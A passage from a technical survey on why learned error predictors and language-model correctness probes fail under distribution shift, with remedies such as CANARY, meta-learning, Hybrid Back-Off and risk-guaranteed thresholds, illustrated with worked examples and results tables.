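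If the predictor ranks new data poorly even when that data resembles its training data, checking how well it ranks the training examples themselves can narrow down the cause. Poor ranking there too suggests an unsuitable loss or too little training, while good ranking suggests that the predictor memorised those examples. Changing only the training loss greatly improved how well Luo and colleagues' ImageNet predictor ranked clean photographs, which is evidence that the original loss was unsuitable. Too little training is only a guess at why ConfidNet did badly on the wildlife camera images, because Jaeger and colleagues list a single training length for that dataset.

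### More mistakes with the same ranking

Error AUROC compares right outputs only with wrong ones, so it depends on how scores are distributed within each group, not on the groups' sizes. If both distributions stay the same, a change in the base model's error rate doesn't affect error AUROC.

Suppose a predictor gives each of the reserve's photographs either a high or a low score. On both the old and new cameras, it gives a high score to 70% of the classifier's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The classifier makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 photographs on the old cameras and 400 on the new ones.

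| | Old cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with high / low scores | 630 / 270 | 420 / 180 |
| Wrong answers with high / low scores | 20 / 80 | 80 / 320 |
| Pairs of one right and one wrong answer | 90,000 | 240,000 |
| Pairs in which the right answer scores higher | 50,400 | 134,400 |
| Tied pairs | 34,200 | 91,200 |
| Error AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error rate among high-scoring answers | 3.1% | 16% |
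| AUGRC | 0.0275 | 0.14 |

If the staff accept every high-scoring answer, their error rate and AUGRC both rise about fivefold. But the predictor ranks mistakes exactly as well as before, so the staff should look for a better classifier instead of retraining the predictor.

Real shifts usually bring new kinds of mistakes, so they rarely leave the score distributions for right and wrong answers both unchanged. When error AUROC falls, at least one of these distributions has changed. To find out which, we can recompute AUROC using right answers from one dataset and wrong answers from the other. Suppose error AUROC falls from 0.93 on photographs from the old cameras to 0.79 on photographs from the new ones. If right answers on the old photographs and wrong answers on the new ones give 0.80, while the opposite pairing gives 0.92, then most of the fall comes from new mistakes that score too high.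 If the two results were swapped, the main problem would be right answers on the new photographs that score too low.

### A changed link between features and errors

When the ranking itself has got worse, the features may no longer contain enough information about errors, or the old predictor may be using that information incorrectly. Training a reference predictor on labelled shifted data, as described earlier, can help show which is the case. It should have the same design and features as the original and learn from about as many mistakes. If it ranks errors well, the features still contain useful information. A poor result is harder to interpret because there may have been too few labels.

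Stacey and colleagues looked for this change in Llama's hidden states using partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the answers' marks vary most strongly. They found two such directions in each set of training answers and plotted the TriviaQA test answers along them. Good and poor answers partly separated when the directions came from TriviaQA training data. They overlapped more when the directions came from mixed data, and the separation largely disappeared when the training data came from another task.

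The next table gives the rank correlation between the marks predicted from these directions and the actual marks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Test dataset | Same dataset | Mixed | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| PubmedQA | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The test answers and their hidden states are the same in every column, so the information can't have disappeared. Linear probes also succeed when they are retrained on each dataset. Stacey and colleagues conclude from both results that the relation between hidden states and correctness changes from one dataset to another.

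This is good evidence that the old rule is wrong for the new data, but it doesn't show what changed, because the datasets differ in subject, difficulty and answer length at once. In PubmedQA, Llama's bare "yes" or "no" answers also form a separate group in the plot. Separating that group from the other answers isn't enough to rank the answers well, and the results on this dataset also depend heavily on who marks them.

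Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran the retraining test more directly. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, a dataset with a different format. The probes' AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, so they ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Probes retrained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The old and new probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states, with a cosine similarity of 0.08.

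Cho and colleagues attribute this to orientation, not missing information. However, an unrelated direction would more naturally give an AUROC near 0.5, so some feature of HaluEval probably reverses the old rule. The result of 0.99 may also come from a superficial difference between right and wrong answers. A probe using only answer length reached 0.54, but that check appears to cover TruthfulQA, not HaluEval. Cho and colleagues also gave the language models ready-made answers, so the results may not carry over to mistakes in text the models write themselves.

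An AUROC well below 0.5 shows that the predictor still picks up a strong signal but ranks examples in reverse. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect from the fourth layer of the language model onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes on layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while probes on middle layers generalised well. One plausible explanation is that the early layers link related words, such as "Paris" and "France", before they process the word "not". If the ranking is reversed, a tester should therefore try other layers before collecting new labels.

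The link changes more in some language models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes between three datasets without retraining them and measured how much more accurate they were than always guessing the more common label. Llama's probes kept 81% of this margin, while Gemma's and Qwen's on average did worse than guessing that label. Accuracy depends on a threshold as well as on ranking, so some of their loss may come from a threshold that doesn't fit the new dataset.

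The link can also hold on a new dataset. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes trained on either GSM8K or OlympiadBench beat all the baselines on the other without retraining. Both datasets test mathematics, which may be why the same rule worked.

### Inputs that look like another class

Some new images may resemble familiar images of the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues built SF-Visuals to look for such cases. The tool reduces a classifier's internal features to three dimensions and shows each image as a dot, with similar images close together. Clicking on a dot opens the image. The tool also picks out the most confident mistakes and shows typical images from each class or site.

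When the New York clinic was held out of training, some of its malignant skin lesions lay deep inside the benign group. These lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training data, and ConfidNet gave some of the resulting mistakes high confidence scores. The opposite happened with the new lesion types, where benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes like those of familiar malignant ones.

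A corruption can have the same effect. Brightening a photograph of a malignant lesion made the skin look lighter and smoother, like the skin around a benign lesion. Brightening a CT scan reduced the contrast between a malignant nodule and its background, which also made the nodule look benign. This may explain some differences between corruptions that look equally mild, because a change in brightness matters more when brightness helps distinguish the classes.

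These explanations are plausible, but Bungert and colleagues based them on selected images rather than a controlled test. On chest X-rays, they could see that the new collection was blurrier but said that further analysis would need a clinical expert. Reducing the features to three dimensions can also distort the distances between images. A tester could check such an explanation by using the original features to find the training images nearest to each confident mistake, then counting how many belong to the wrongly predicted class. Repeating this for correct predictions from the same site would provide a baseline.

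Lookalikes also don't explain most of ConfidNet's confident mistakes on the New York images. Most of these mistakes lay near the boundary between benign and malignant, where a good confidence score should be low. That points to a fault in the predictor. Comparing different methods' scores on the same mistake can also reveal such faults. For one image from a new clinic, the maximum softmax probability was low enough to catch the mistake, but the Deep Gamblers score was high.

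Wrong labels may account for some confident mistakes here, as they did on CIFAR-10. One skin lesion labelled malignant lay so deep in the benign group that Bungert and colleagues suspected either a rare lesion type or a wrong label.

### Too few mistakes or too narrow a range

Accurate base models give an error predictor few mistakes to learn from, as happened with the SciQ answers. The shortage is worse with the vision transformer that Jaeger and colleagues used, which made only about 12 mistakes per 1,000 familiar CIFAR-10 images. A predictor could plausibly learn a poor rule from so few.

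The mistakes used to train the predictor may also be too similar. A predictor trained on thousands of mistakes on blurred night photographs would learn little about mistakes caused by glare from a new flash.

A tester can separate the two causes by first adding more examples from the original source, then returning to the original number of examples but drawing them from several sources. Stacey and colleagues did something close to the first test. When the middle-layer probe was trained on a different task from the one it was tested on, its prediction-rejection ratio was 0.30 with the original amount of training data, 0.17 with twice as much, and 0.32 with four times as much. These changes show no clear trend and could largely be chance, since repeated runs in this setting had a standard deviation of 0.05.

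Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained question-only probes on trivia. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough for a probe to work well on other factual questions, but no number of them helped on GSM8K's math problems. Even if the language model got only a tenth of the full 48,540 trivia questions wrong, the probe had more than 4,800 mistakes to learn from. It therefore seems to have failed on math because its training questions were too narrow in range, not because it had too few examples.

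There is also some direct evidence that variety helps. In ProbeDrift, which keeps the number of training examples fixed, the middle-layer probe for Llama did better on short answers when trained on nine datasets than on a single dataset for the same task. However, some of the nine also resembled the test data more closely. Cho and colleagues found that training on several datasets raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar ones from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, but by at most 0.05 for three GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models were smaller and had no instruction tuning, so the study can't show which difference limited the gain.

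None of these experiments varied the number of mistakes while keeping the number of examples constant. A tester could do this by replacing half of the mistakes in the training set with correct answers and retraining. If the ranking on shifted data barely changes, a shortage of mistakes is unlikely to be the main problem.

### What the maximum softmax probability leaves out

The simple score also has a weakness, because it reduces all of a classifier's features to one number. Suppose a classifier that tells deer from lynx computes two features, but only the first affects its class scores. Photographs with features (1, 0) and (1, 6) might then both get a maximum softmax probability of 0.88. If the second feature measures glare from the flash, and glare causes mistakes, the simple score can't separate the two photographs, but a predictor that uses both features could.

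Shin and Kim make the argument for larger networks. The last layer of a classifier turns the features **f** into class scores **z** = W**f** + **b**, and the softmax turns these into probabilities, the largest of which is the score *s*. The chain rule gives the direction in feature space in which *s* changes fastest:

gradient of *s* with respect to **f** = Wᵀ × (gradient of *s* with respect to **z**)

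Very small changes to the features affect the score almost entirely along a single direction. In a vision transformer with 768 features, the other 767 dimensions are at right angles to that direction, so very small changes along them leave the score almost unchanged. The 1,000 class scores can preserve all 768 features, so the information is lost when they are reduced to one number.

The figure of 767 overstates the problem. Shin and Kim point out that the simple score is insensitive to those directions only locally, because the gradient's direction differs from image to image. A large change that starts out at right angles to the gradient can still alter the score. They also say that their argument gives only a necessary condition for a useful second score. Such a score must vary in directions that the simple score misses, but many of those directions may be unrelated to errors. In their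 tests on shifted ImageNet images, a distance based on all 768 features had an average error AUROC of 0.494, compared with 0.854 for the maximum softmax probability. CANARY, which adds a more selective distance to the simple score, raised the average by less than 0.001 on the same transformer.

The same mathematics applies to any smooth score, including a learned predictor's output. A learned predictor can still help because its score depends on directions learned from labelled mistakes, although those directions may be wrong for new data. Mistakes on images that look typical of the wrong class are harder to catch. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY misses these mistakes when nothing in the classifier's features looks unusual, and they suggest adding signals from outside those features, such as the raw image.

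## Training a predictor that transfers better

If an error predictor fails because it was trained on too few mistakes or on mistakes that were too similar, the obvious repair is to add more mistakes or more varied ones. Other repairs change how the predictor is trained, which features it uses, or how much weight its output gets in the final score. Each of these repairs has raised error AUROC or a similar measure on some shifted data. A user also needs to know whether the repair works on a kind of shift that played no part in its design, and whether anyone outside the original team has reproduced the result.

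### Adding one outside dataset

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, asked whether a predictor benefits from seeing some unfamiliar data, even if users later bring unfamiliar data of another kind. Their base model had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD. The method has three steps:

1. Run the base model on new SQuAD questions and on questions from one outside dataset, and mark its answers.
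2. Train a small predictor on the mixture. It reads the base model's highest softmax probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer.
3. Test it on SQuAD questions mixed with questions from a different outside dataset.

At a threshold where 80% of the accepted answers were right, the predictor covered 56% of the questions, compared with 48% for the softmax probability alone. That is 64 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones per 1,000 questions.

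The third step tests transfer because the test's outside questions come from a dataset that the predictor was not trained on. But every dataset consists of questions about a passage, so the predictor was not tested on a new task. Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions in the test also creates the pooling problem described earlier for fog, since a predictor can gain coverage just by detecting which questions come from outside SQuAD.

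Later work supports the general idea more than the size of the gain. In ProbeDrift, mixed training data also helped Llama's probe on short answers, but not enough for it to beat the sequence probability. Kamath and colleagues' predictor may have done better than the probes because it takes the softmax probabilities as input, so it starts from the simple score and only has to learn corrections to it.

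### Manufacturing mistakes

An accurate base model makes few mistakes on familiar data, so an error predictor has few to learn from, and a team may have no outside data to add. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) create additional mistakes for training. Their base model assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, and their predictor, ObsNet, uses the base model's internal activations to estimate which pixels are misclassified.

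ObsNet learns from mistakes produced by local adversarial attacks. Each attack slightly alters the pixels in one region of a training image, in the direction that most disturbs the base model's output there. The base model then mislabels much of the region, and ObsNet learns to mark the mislabeled pixels as wrong. The attack needs no new labels, since the correct class of each pixel stays the same, and it adds nothing to the running time after training.

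ObsNet did better than existing methods on three benchmarks of street scenes containing objects that the base model had never learned. An unknown animal on the road is quite different from a small adversarial change, so the test shift was not a copy of the training shift. However, the local attacks used in training were chosen to imitate unknown objects. The benchmarks also measure how well a score picks out unusual objects, not how well it ranks ordinary mistakes. A predictor trained this way might still fail to flag the error when glare makes the base model mistake a lynx for a deer.

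### Practising on a deliberately different split

A team can also create variety by dividing its existing data. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains the predictor on one batch and checks at every step whether what it just learned also helps on a second, different batch. This is a form of *meta-learning*, training a model so that what it learns carries over to other data.

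The algorithm alternates between two ways of making the second batch differ from the first. In odd-numbered steps, it gives the second batch a different error rate by picking the share of correct outputs at random between 0% and 100%. In even-numbered steps, it uses images of a different style. To do this, it sorts the training images into six clusters by the averages and spreads of the predictor's convolutional features, then draws the two batches from different clusters.

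Let φ stand for the predictor's parameters. L₁ is the loss on the first batch, L₂ is the loss on the second, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a trial step on the first batch: φ′ = φ − α∇L₁(φ)
2. Measure the trial version on the second batch: L₂(φ′)
3. Discard φ′ and make the real update: φ ← φ − β∇[L₁(φ) + L₂(φ′)]

The constants α and β set the size of the trial step and of the real one. A standard approximation for small α shows what the trial step contributes:

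L₂(φ′) ≈ L₂(φ) − α ∇L₁(φ) · ∇L₂(φ)

The product of the two gradients in the final term is large when they point the same way. Minimising the total therefore favours parameters at which a change that lowers the loss on one batch also lowers it on the other. Suppose the reserve's first batch contains night photographs and the second contains daytime ones. Predicting errors on dark images would lower the loss on the first batch but not on the second, so the predictor is less likely to learn that rule.

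The tests on shifted data use depth estimation, in which a network estimates the distance to every point in a photograph. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true distance. The base model outputs distances instead of class probabilities, so it has no maximum softmax probability. Qu and colleagues change only the training of an existing error predictor, SLURP. KITTI and Cityscapes are collections of street scenes. The table gives error AUROC.

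| Predictor's training data | Test data | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble disagreement | SLURP, usual training | SLURP, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.686 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| KITTI | Cityscapes | 0.420 | 0.501 | 0.400 | 0.601 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes | 0.705 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.933 |
| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, heavy fog | 0.665 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.938 |
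| KITTI, then Cityscapes | Cityscapes, heavy rain | 0.715 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.909 |

Meta-learning seems pointless on KITTI itself, where it adds only 0.003. On Cityscapes, it adds 0.201 to a predictor that had ranked mistakes worse than chance. The resulting score of 0.601 is still too low to be much use, so anyone moving from one dataset to the other would need some labelled images from the new one.

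The results for fog and rain are harder to interpret because meta-learning also helps a lot in clear weather once the predictor has trained on Cityscapes. Its lead over the usual training is 0.084 in clear weather, 0.137 in heavy fog and 0.052 in heavy rain. The usual version ranks mistakes slightly better in heavy rain than in clear weather, and the meta-learned version slightly worse. The meta-learned version is better in all three conditions, but only the fog result shows that it is more robust to the shift.

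Simpler fixes helped much less. KITTI has 499 right outputs for every wrong one, so Qu and colleagues tried showing the predictor mistakes more often and blending pairs of training images. Together, these changes raised the result from 0.400 to 0.431 on Cityscapes and from 0.801 to 0.853 in heavy fog. Training on both batches without the trial step reached 0.829 in heavy fog, so the trial step seems to account for most of the gain.

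None of the clusters contained foggy or rainy versions of the training images, so these kinds of shift are new to the predictor. The researchers had already seen results on them, though, because they compared different settings on the same Cityscapes, fog and rain test sets. Such large gains from a change in training procedure should be checked independently, but the comparisons published in 2026 by Stacey and colleagues and by Shin and Kim do not include meta-learning. The method also makes training slower, because it needs second-order gradients to account for how φ affects the trial step when making the real update.

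For image classifiers, Qu and colleagues tested only on data from the training source. On ImageNet, meta-learning raised the error AUROC of the steep slope predictor from 0.737 to 0.786, but they again didn't compare it with the maximum softmax probability. Shin and Kim found that this simple score had an AUROC of 0.848 to 0.884 on nine other ImageNet classifiers. The comparison is indirect because the classifiers differ, but it suggests that the improved predictor would still do worse than the score it was meant to replace.

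### Choosing which activations a probe reads

A probe's designer must choose which layer of the language model to use and how to combine the activations for many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) into a single list of numbers. Stacey and colleagues varied both choices and kept the rest of the probe the same. The table shows the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over six language models and three datasets (SciQ, TriviaQA and PubmedQA).

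| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Mixed | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Last layer, averaged over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 12 layers before the middle, averaged over the answer | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The first three rows differ little on familiar data, but the first is far better than the other two when the training data comes from another task. A designer who tested only on familiar data might therefore pick the last layer out of habit. Reading one randomly chosen token of the answer is an even clearer example. On Llama and Gemma, it scored well below reading the last token on familiar data (0.42 against 0.57) but slightly above it on average over the two shifted settings (0.22 against 0.20).

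Tests on in-distribution data hide these effects because a feature that correlates with correctness in one dataset improves predictions there, even if it doesn't elsewhere. Following the advice to tune only on in-distribution data would therefore leave the choice of layer almost to chance. A tester can instead choose the layer on one out-of-distribution dataset and report results on another, much as Kamath and colleagues did with their training data. The final test is still fair because the second dataset wasn't used to choose the layer.

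The middle layer isn't best for every model. For Qwen-2.5-3B, a layer eight places later scored 0.34 in the mixed setting, compared with 0.09 for the middle one. The evidence for middle layers also comes from comparing layers on the same shifted datasets that Stacey and colleagues report results for, so other datasets might favour other layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* provides some outside support, as it found that probes on middle layers worked on negated statements when probes on early layers failed. There is less outside evidence for averaging over the answer.

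The probe's design mattered less than its input. Adding or removing layers changed the results on shifted data by at most 0.04, and a small transformer did no better than the simple network. A linear probe did about as well when trained by gradient descent, scoring 0.24 in the mixed setting and 0.26 on another task. It scored only 0.12 and 0.05 when a formula computed its best fit to the training data directly, probably because the exact fit follows quirks of that data more closely.

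More extensive training didn't solve the problem either. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on 10,000 examples with labels for individual names and facts, and also fine-tuned the language model. When Stacey and colleagues tested this probe, its average ratio was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. The ordinary middle-layer probe, trained on 1,800 examples from mixed datasets, reached 0.46 and 0.03. The comparison is a little unfair to the Obeso probe, which was built to check single facts, not whole answers.

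No choice of layer, averaging method or probe design fixed the ranking for long answers graded by AlignScore. On PubmedQA, none of the versions tested scored above 0.01 in the mixed setting.

### Choosing who marks the training answers

The marks used in training are another choice that looks different on familiar and shifted data. Stacey and colleagues trained middle-layer probes for Llama on marks from either AlignScore or GPT-5, then tested them with several marking methods. These are the averages for SciQ and TriviaQA:

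| Test marks | Training marks | Same dataset | Mixed | Several, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Exact match | AlignScore | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

When test answers are marked by exact match, training the probe on GPT-5's marks instead of AlignScore's lowers its score by 0.20 on familiar data but makes little difference on shifted data. Part of what the AlignScore-trained probe learned was evidently useful only on the dataset it came from. Stacey and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's marks are the more general training signal for short answers, but the evidence is thin. When AlignScore marks the test answers, the gains on shifted data are 0.04 and 0.01, about the size of the variation between repeated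 training runs. The larger gain, from 0.61 to 0.72, appears only when GPT-5 marks both the training and the test answers, so the probe may partly be learning the quirks of GPT-5's marking.

Paying for better marks is most worthwhile for long answers, where the earlier PubmedQA results depended heavily on the marking method.

### Falling back on the sequence probability

Since the probe is useful on familiar short answers and the sequence probability is better on unfamiliar ones, a system could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues' *Hybrid Back-Off* does this gradually. It measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of the training answers, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the training data spread in each direction. It then finds where this distance would rank among the training answers' own distances. The result, *R*, runs from near 0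 for the most typical answers to near 1 for the least typical. The weights are

weight of the sequence probability = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and 1 otherwise

weight of the probe = 1 − weight of the sequence probability

The final score is the weighted sum of the two scores, after converting each to a rank so that they share a scale. For an answer with R = 0.2, the sequence probability has a weight of 70% and the probe has a weight of 30%. If the distance exceeds that of half the training answers, the probe's weight is zero.

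This is a cautious rule even on familiar data. If new answers from the same source have values of *R* spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of them ignore the probe and its average weight is only 1/8. Yet that is enough to help:

| Short answers | Same dataset | Mixed | One, same task | Several, other task | One, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
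| Llama, sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, Hybrid Back-Off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under the three larger shifts, the hybrid relies almost entirely on the sequence probability, so it avoids the probe's losses but only matches the sequence probability. In the mixed setting, the distance doesn't always show that the probe has become unreliable, and on Gemma the hybrid does slightly worse than the sequence probability alone.

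Letting the predictor learn how to use the sequence probability works less well. One earlier hybrid gives this probability to a trained predictor as an extra feature. On Llama, it scored 0.60 on familiar short answers but 0.30 in the mixed setting and 0.05 after training on one dataset for the same task. A predictor can evidently learn to rely on the wrong features even when a better one is available. Access to the softmax probabilities therefore can't be the whole reason for Kamath and colleagues' success.

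Hybrid Back-Off falls back on a simple score that isn't useful for long answers. On familiar data, the hybrid scores only 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma for these answers, while the probe alone reaches 0.32 on both. The method also ranks each answer against the rest of the test set, so it can't score answers one at a time. A fixed set of earlier answers could serve as the reference instead, but Stacey and colleagues didn't test this.

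They used SciQ to choose between two versions of the formula. Leaving SciQ out barely changes the results for Llama, so that choice isn't responsible for the gain. But the idea came from seeing how probes behaved on these datasets, and the method hasn't yet been tested on a shift from outside ProbeDrift or by another group.

### CANARY: comparing an image with correct ones

CANARY, Shin and Kim's method for image classifiers, avoids the shortage of mistakes by learning what correctly classified images look like. It leaves the classifier frozen and adds a second score to the maximum softmax probability:

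1. Collect the classifier's final features for the training images that it gets right, and find the 512 directions along which they vary most.
2. Subtract the average features from those of each image and remove the part that lies along these directions. The rest is the *residual*.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among correct training images of the predicted class.
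4. Convert this distance to *s*ᵣ, the share of correct validation images with a larger distance. An untypical image gets a low value. Convert the maximum softmax probability to *s*ₘ in a similar way, so that a low value again signals doubt.
5. Combine the two with a weight *w*:

S = w · ln(sₘ) + (1 − w) · ln(sᵣ)

Suppose *w* is 0.8. A photograph with sₘ = 0.40 and sᵣ = 0.05 scores −1.33, and another with sₘ = 0.30 and sᵣ = 0.60 scores −1.07. The second ranks higher, although the classifier was less sure of it, because the first looks too unlike correct examples of its predicted class.

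Shin and Kim use labelled mistakes only to tune *w*, which they do on clean validation images. Unlike Hybrid Back-Off, CANARY compares each image with a fixed validation set, so it can score images one at a time.

The second step removes the main directions because these mostly separate the classes, and the softmax score already uses that information. Shin and Kim's experiments support this reasoning. Comparing an image with its predicted class, instead of with all classes together, raised the error AUROC by 0.056 when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.002 when they combined it with the softmax score. They kept the comparison by class because it made the combined score more reliable on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers.

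The main tests cover five classifiers and 77 shifted test sets. ImageNet-C provides 75 of these sets, one for each combination of corruption and severity. The other two are ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat the maximum softmax probability on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 pairings of classifier and test set, and on error AUROC in 379. Its worst loss in error AUROC was 0.0002. The next table shows the size of the gains and adds results for ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs.

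| Classifier | Weight *w* | Simple score, clean images | Simple score, average of 77 shifts | CANARY, average of 77 shifts | Gain on ImageNet-R | Gain on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.876 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.861 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
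| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.848 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.028 | 0.017 |

The gains are less impressive than the count of 382 suggests. Even for EfficientNet-B4, CANARY correctly orders on average only about nine more of every 1,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The tests are also far from independent, since 375 of the 385 use corrupted copies of the same photographs. They do show that adding CANARY is very unlikely to do harm on this kind of data.

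The gains are larger where the simple score is weaker on clean images, so a team can estimate the benefit before deployment. Shin and Kim checked this with a second version of ViT-B/16 that had the same design and pretraining but different fine-tuning. Its simple score was weaker (0.865 against 0.878), and CANARY's average gain was 0.0042, compared with 0.0008 for the first version. If tuning gives a weight of 0.95, the gain will probably be small.

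CANARY isn't always the best score on natural shifts. On ImageNet-R, an untrained score called fDBD, which uses an image's distance from the classifier's decision boundaries, beat CANARY for all five classifiers. But in other tests, fDBD fell as much as 0.066 below the simple score. CANARY suits a team that doesn't know which shift to expect and wants to avoid such losses.

CANARY's tests on new kinds of shift are better than those of most remedies. Shin and Kim set the weight using only clean images and held out ObjectNet as a further check. This check matters because ImageNet-A had helped to justify the design. They also tried two classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, where CANARY matched or beat the simple score in 136 of 150 tests and never lost by more than 0.0004. No other group seems to have repeated these results yet. The method needs only about 0.6 GB of stored features for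 ViT-B/16 and 50 microseconds per image.

None of the 19 other scores in the comparison comes from a predictor trained on the classifier's mistakes. Shin and Kim mention ConfidNet but didn't test it, so we can't tell from their results whether learning from correct examples works better than learning from mistakes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images in FD-Shifts, ConfidNet beat the simple score by 0.013. That is more than CANARY's average gain on any of the five classifiers, but the FD-Shifts test used different images and an older network.

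CANARY's formula could also combine the simple score with ConfidNet's output instead of the distance. Choosing the weight on clean images would be risky, because a learned predictor often has its largest lead on familiar data. On the tissue slides, ConfidNet lost more than half of its lead at the new hospital, so a weight chosen at the familiar hospitals would probably give it too much influence. It would be better to choose the weight on labelled slides from one additional hospital, as long as the final test used slides from another.

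## Setting a threshold that must hold on shifted data

Even with a predictor that ranks errors well on new data, a system needs a threshold to decide when to answer and when to ask for help. People usually choose that threshold on familiar data. On shifted data, it can let through more mistakes even when the ranking is as good as before.

Suppose the threshold from the earlier corruption example, which accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, filters the answers of ConfidNet's CIFAR-10 classifier (94.3% accurate on clean images and 72.8% on corrupted ones). For every 1,000 images, the results are:

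| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 754 | 582 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 | 54 |
| Coverage | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| Selective risk | 1.5% | 8.5% |

The error rate among accepted answers is almost six times as high on corrupted images. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds of an error among accepted outputs = odds of an error among all outputs × (share of wrong outputs accepted ÷ share of right outputs accepted)

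The factor in brackets is 0.25 in both columns, but the odds of an error among all outputs rise from 0.06 to 0.37. To bring the risk back to 1.5% while still accepting 80% of right answers, the threshold would have to accept only about 3% of wrong answers.

Real shifts usually change the acceptance rates too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that as shifts grew, the curve of accuracy against coverage fell further below the best possible one. Temperature scaling improved calibration but didn't close this gap, and a new threshold can't either, because it only picks a different point on the same curve.

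### A threshold with a guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, devised a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps selective risk below a chosen limit. The user also picks δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect *m* labelled outputs and sort them by confidence score.
2. Try a threshold in the middle of the list, and count the accepted outputs (*n*) and the mistakes among them (*k*).
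3. Find the risk *b* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer mistakes among *n* outputs equals δ divided by the number of steps in the search. This *b* is an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. If *b* is below the limit, try a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes about log₂ *m* steps.

With 1,000 labelled outputs, the search takes 10 steps, so δ = 0.1 allows a probability of 0.01 for each step. If a threshold accepts 300 outputs and all are correct, *b* solves (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.01, which gives 1.5%, so 300 outputs are too few to support a limit of 1%.

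Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure with the maximum softmax probability and δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a 1% risk limit let the classifier answer 78.6% of test images, with an actual risk of 0.92%. On CIFAR-100, a 15% limit let it answer 67.5%, with an actual risk of 13.3%, but a 2% limit let it answer only 21%. The procedure works with any confidence score, including a learned predictor's. If the score ranks predictions poorly, the search may end with a bound far from the limit.

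The guarantee assumes that the labelled outputs and all future ones are independent draws from the same source. Jaeger and colleagues tested it when this assumption fails, using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They set thresholds on clean validation images with a limit of 15% and several values of δ. The guarantee held on familiar test images, where any excess over the limit was negligible, but began to fail on corrupted images.

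The fall in accuracy alone could push the risk well above its limit. ConfidNet's classifier was right on 73.3% of clean CIFAR-100 images and, on average, 44.9% of corrupted ones. Suppose a threshold has a risk of exactly 15% on clean images. If it accepted the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers on corrupted images, its risk there would be about 37%. ConfidNet's scores probably fall under corruption, so the threshold would accept fewer answers and the risk would rise less.

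Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a smaller δ might offset some expected shift, because it produces a stricter threshold. This safeguard is fragile because the extra strictness protects against an unlucky labelled sample, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With about 600 accepted images and a risk limit of 15%, the observed error rate has to be roughly 3 percentage points below the limit for δ = 0.1 and 5 points below for δ = 0.001. With a hundred times as many images, both margins shrink to around half a point. A team that wants room for a shift should lower the risk limit itself.

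### Labelling a small sample

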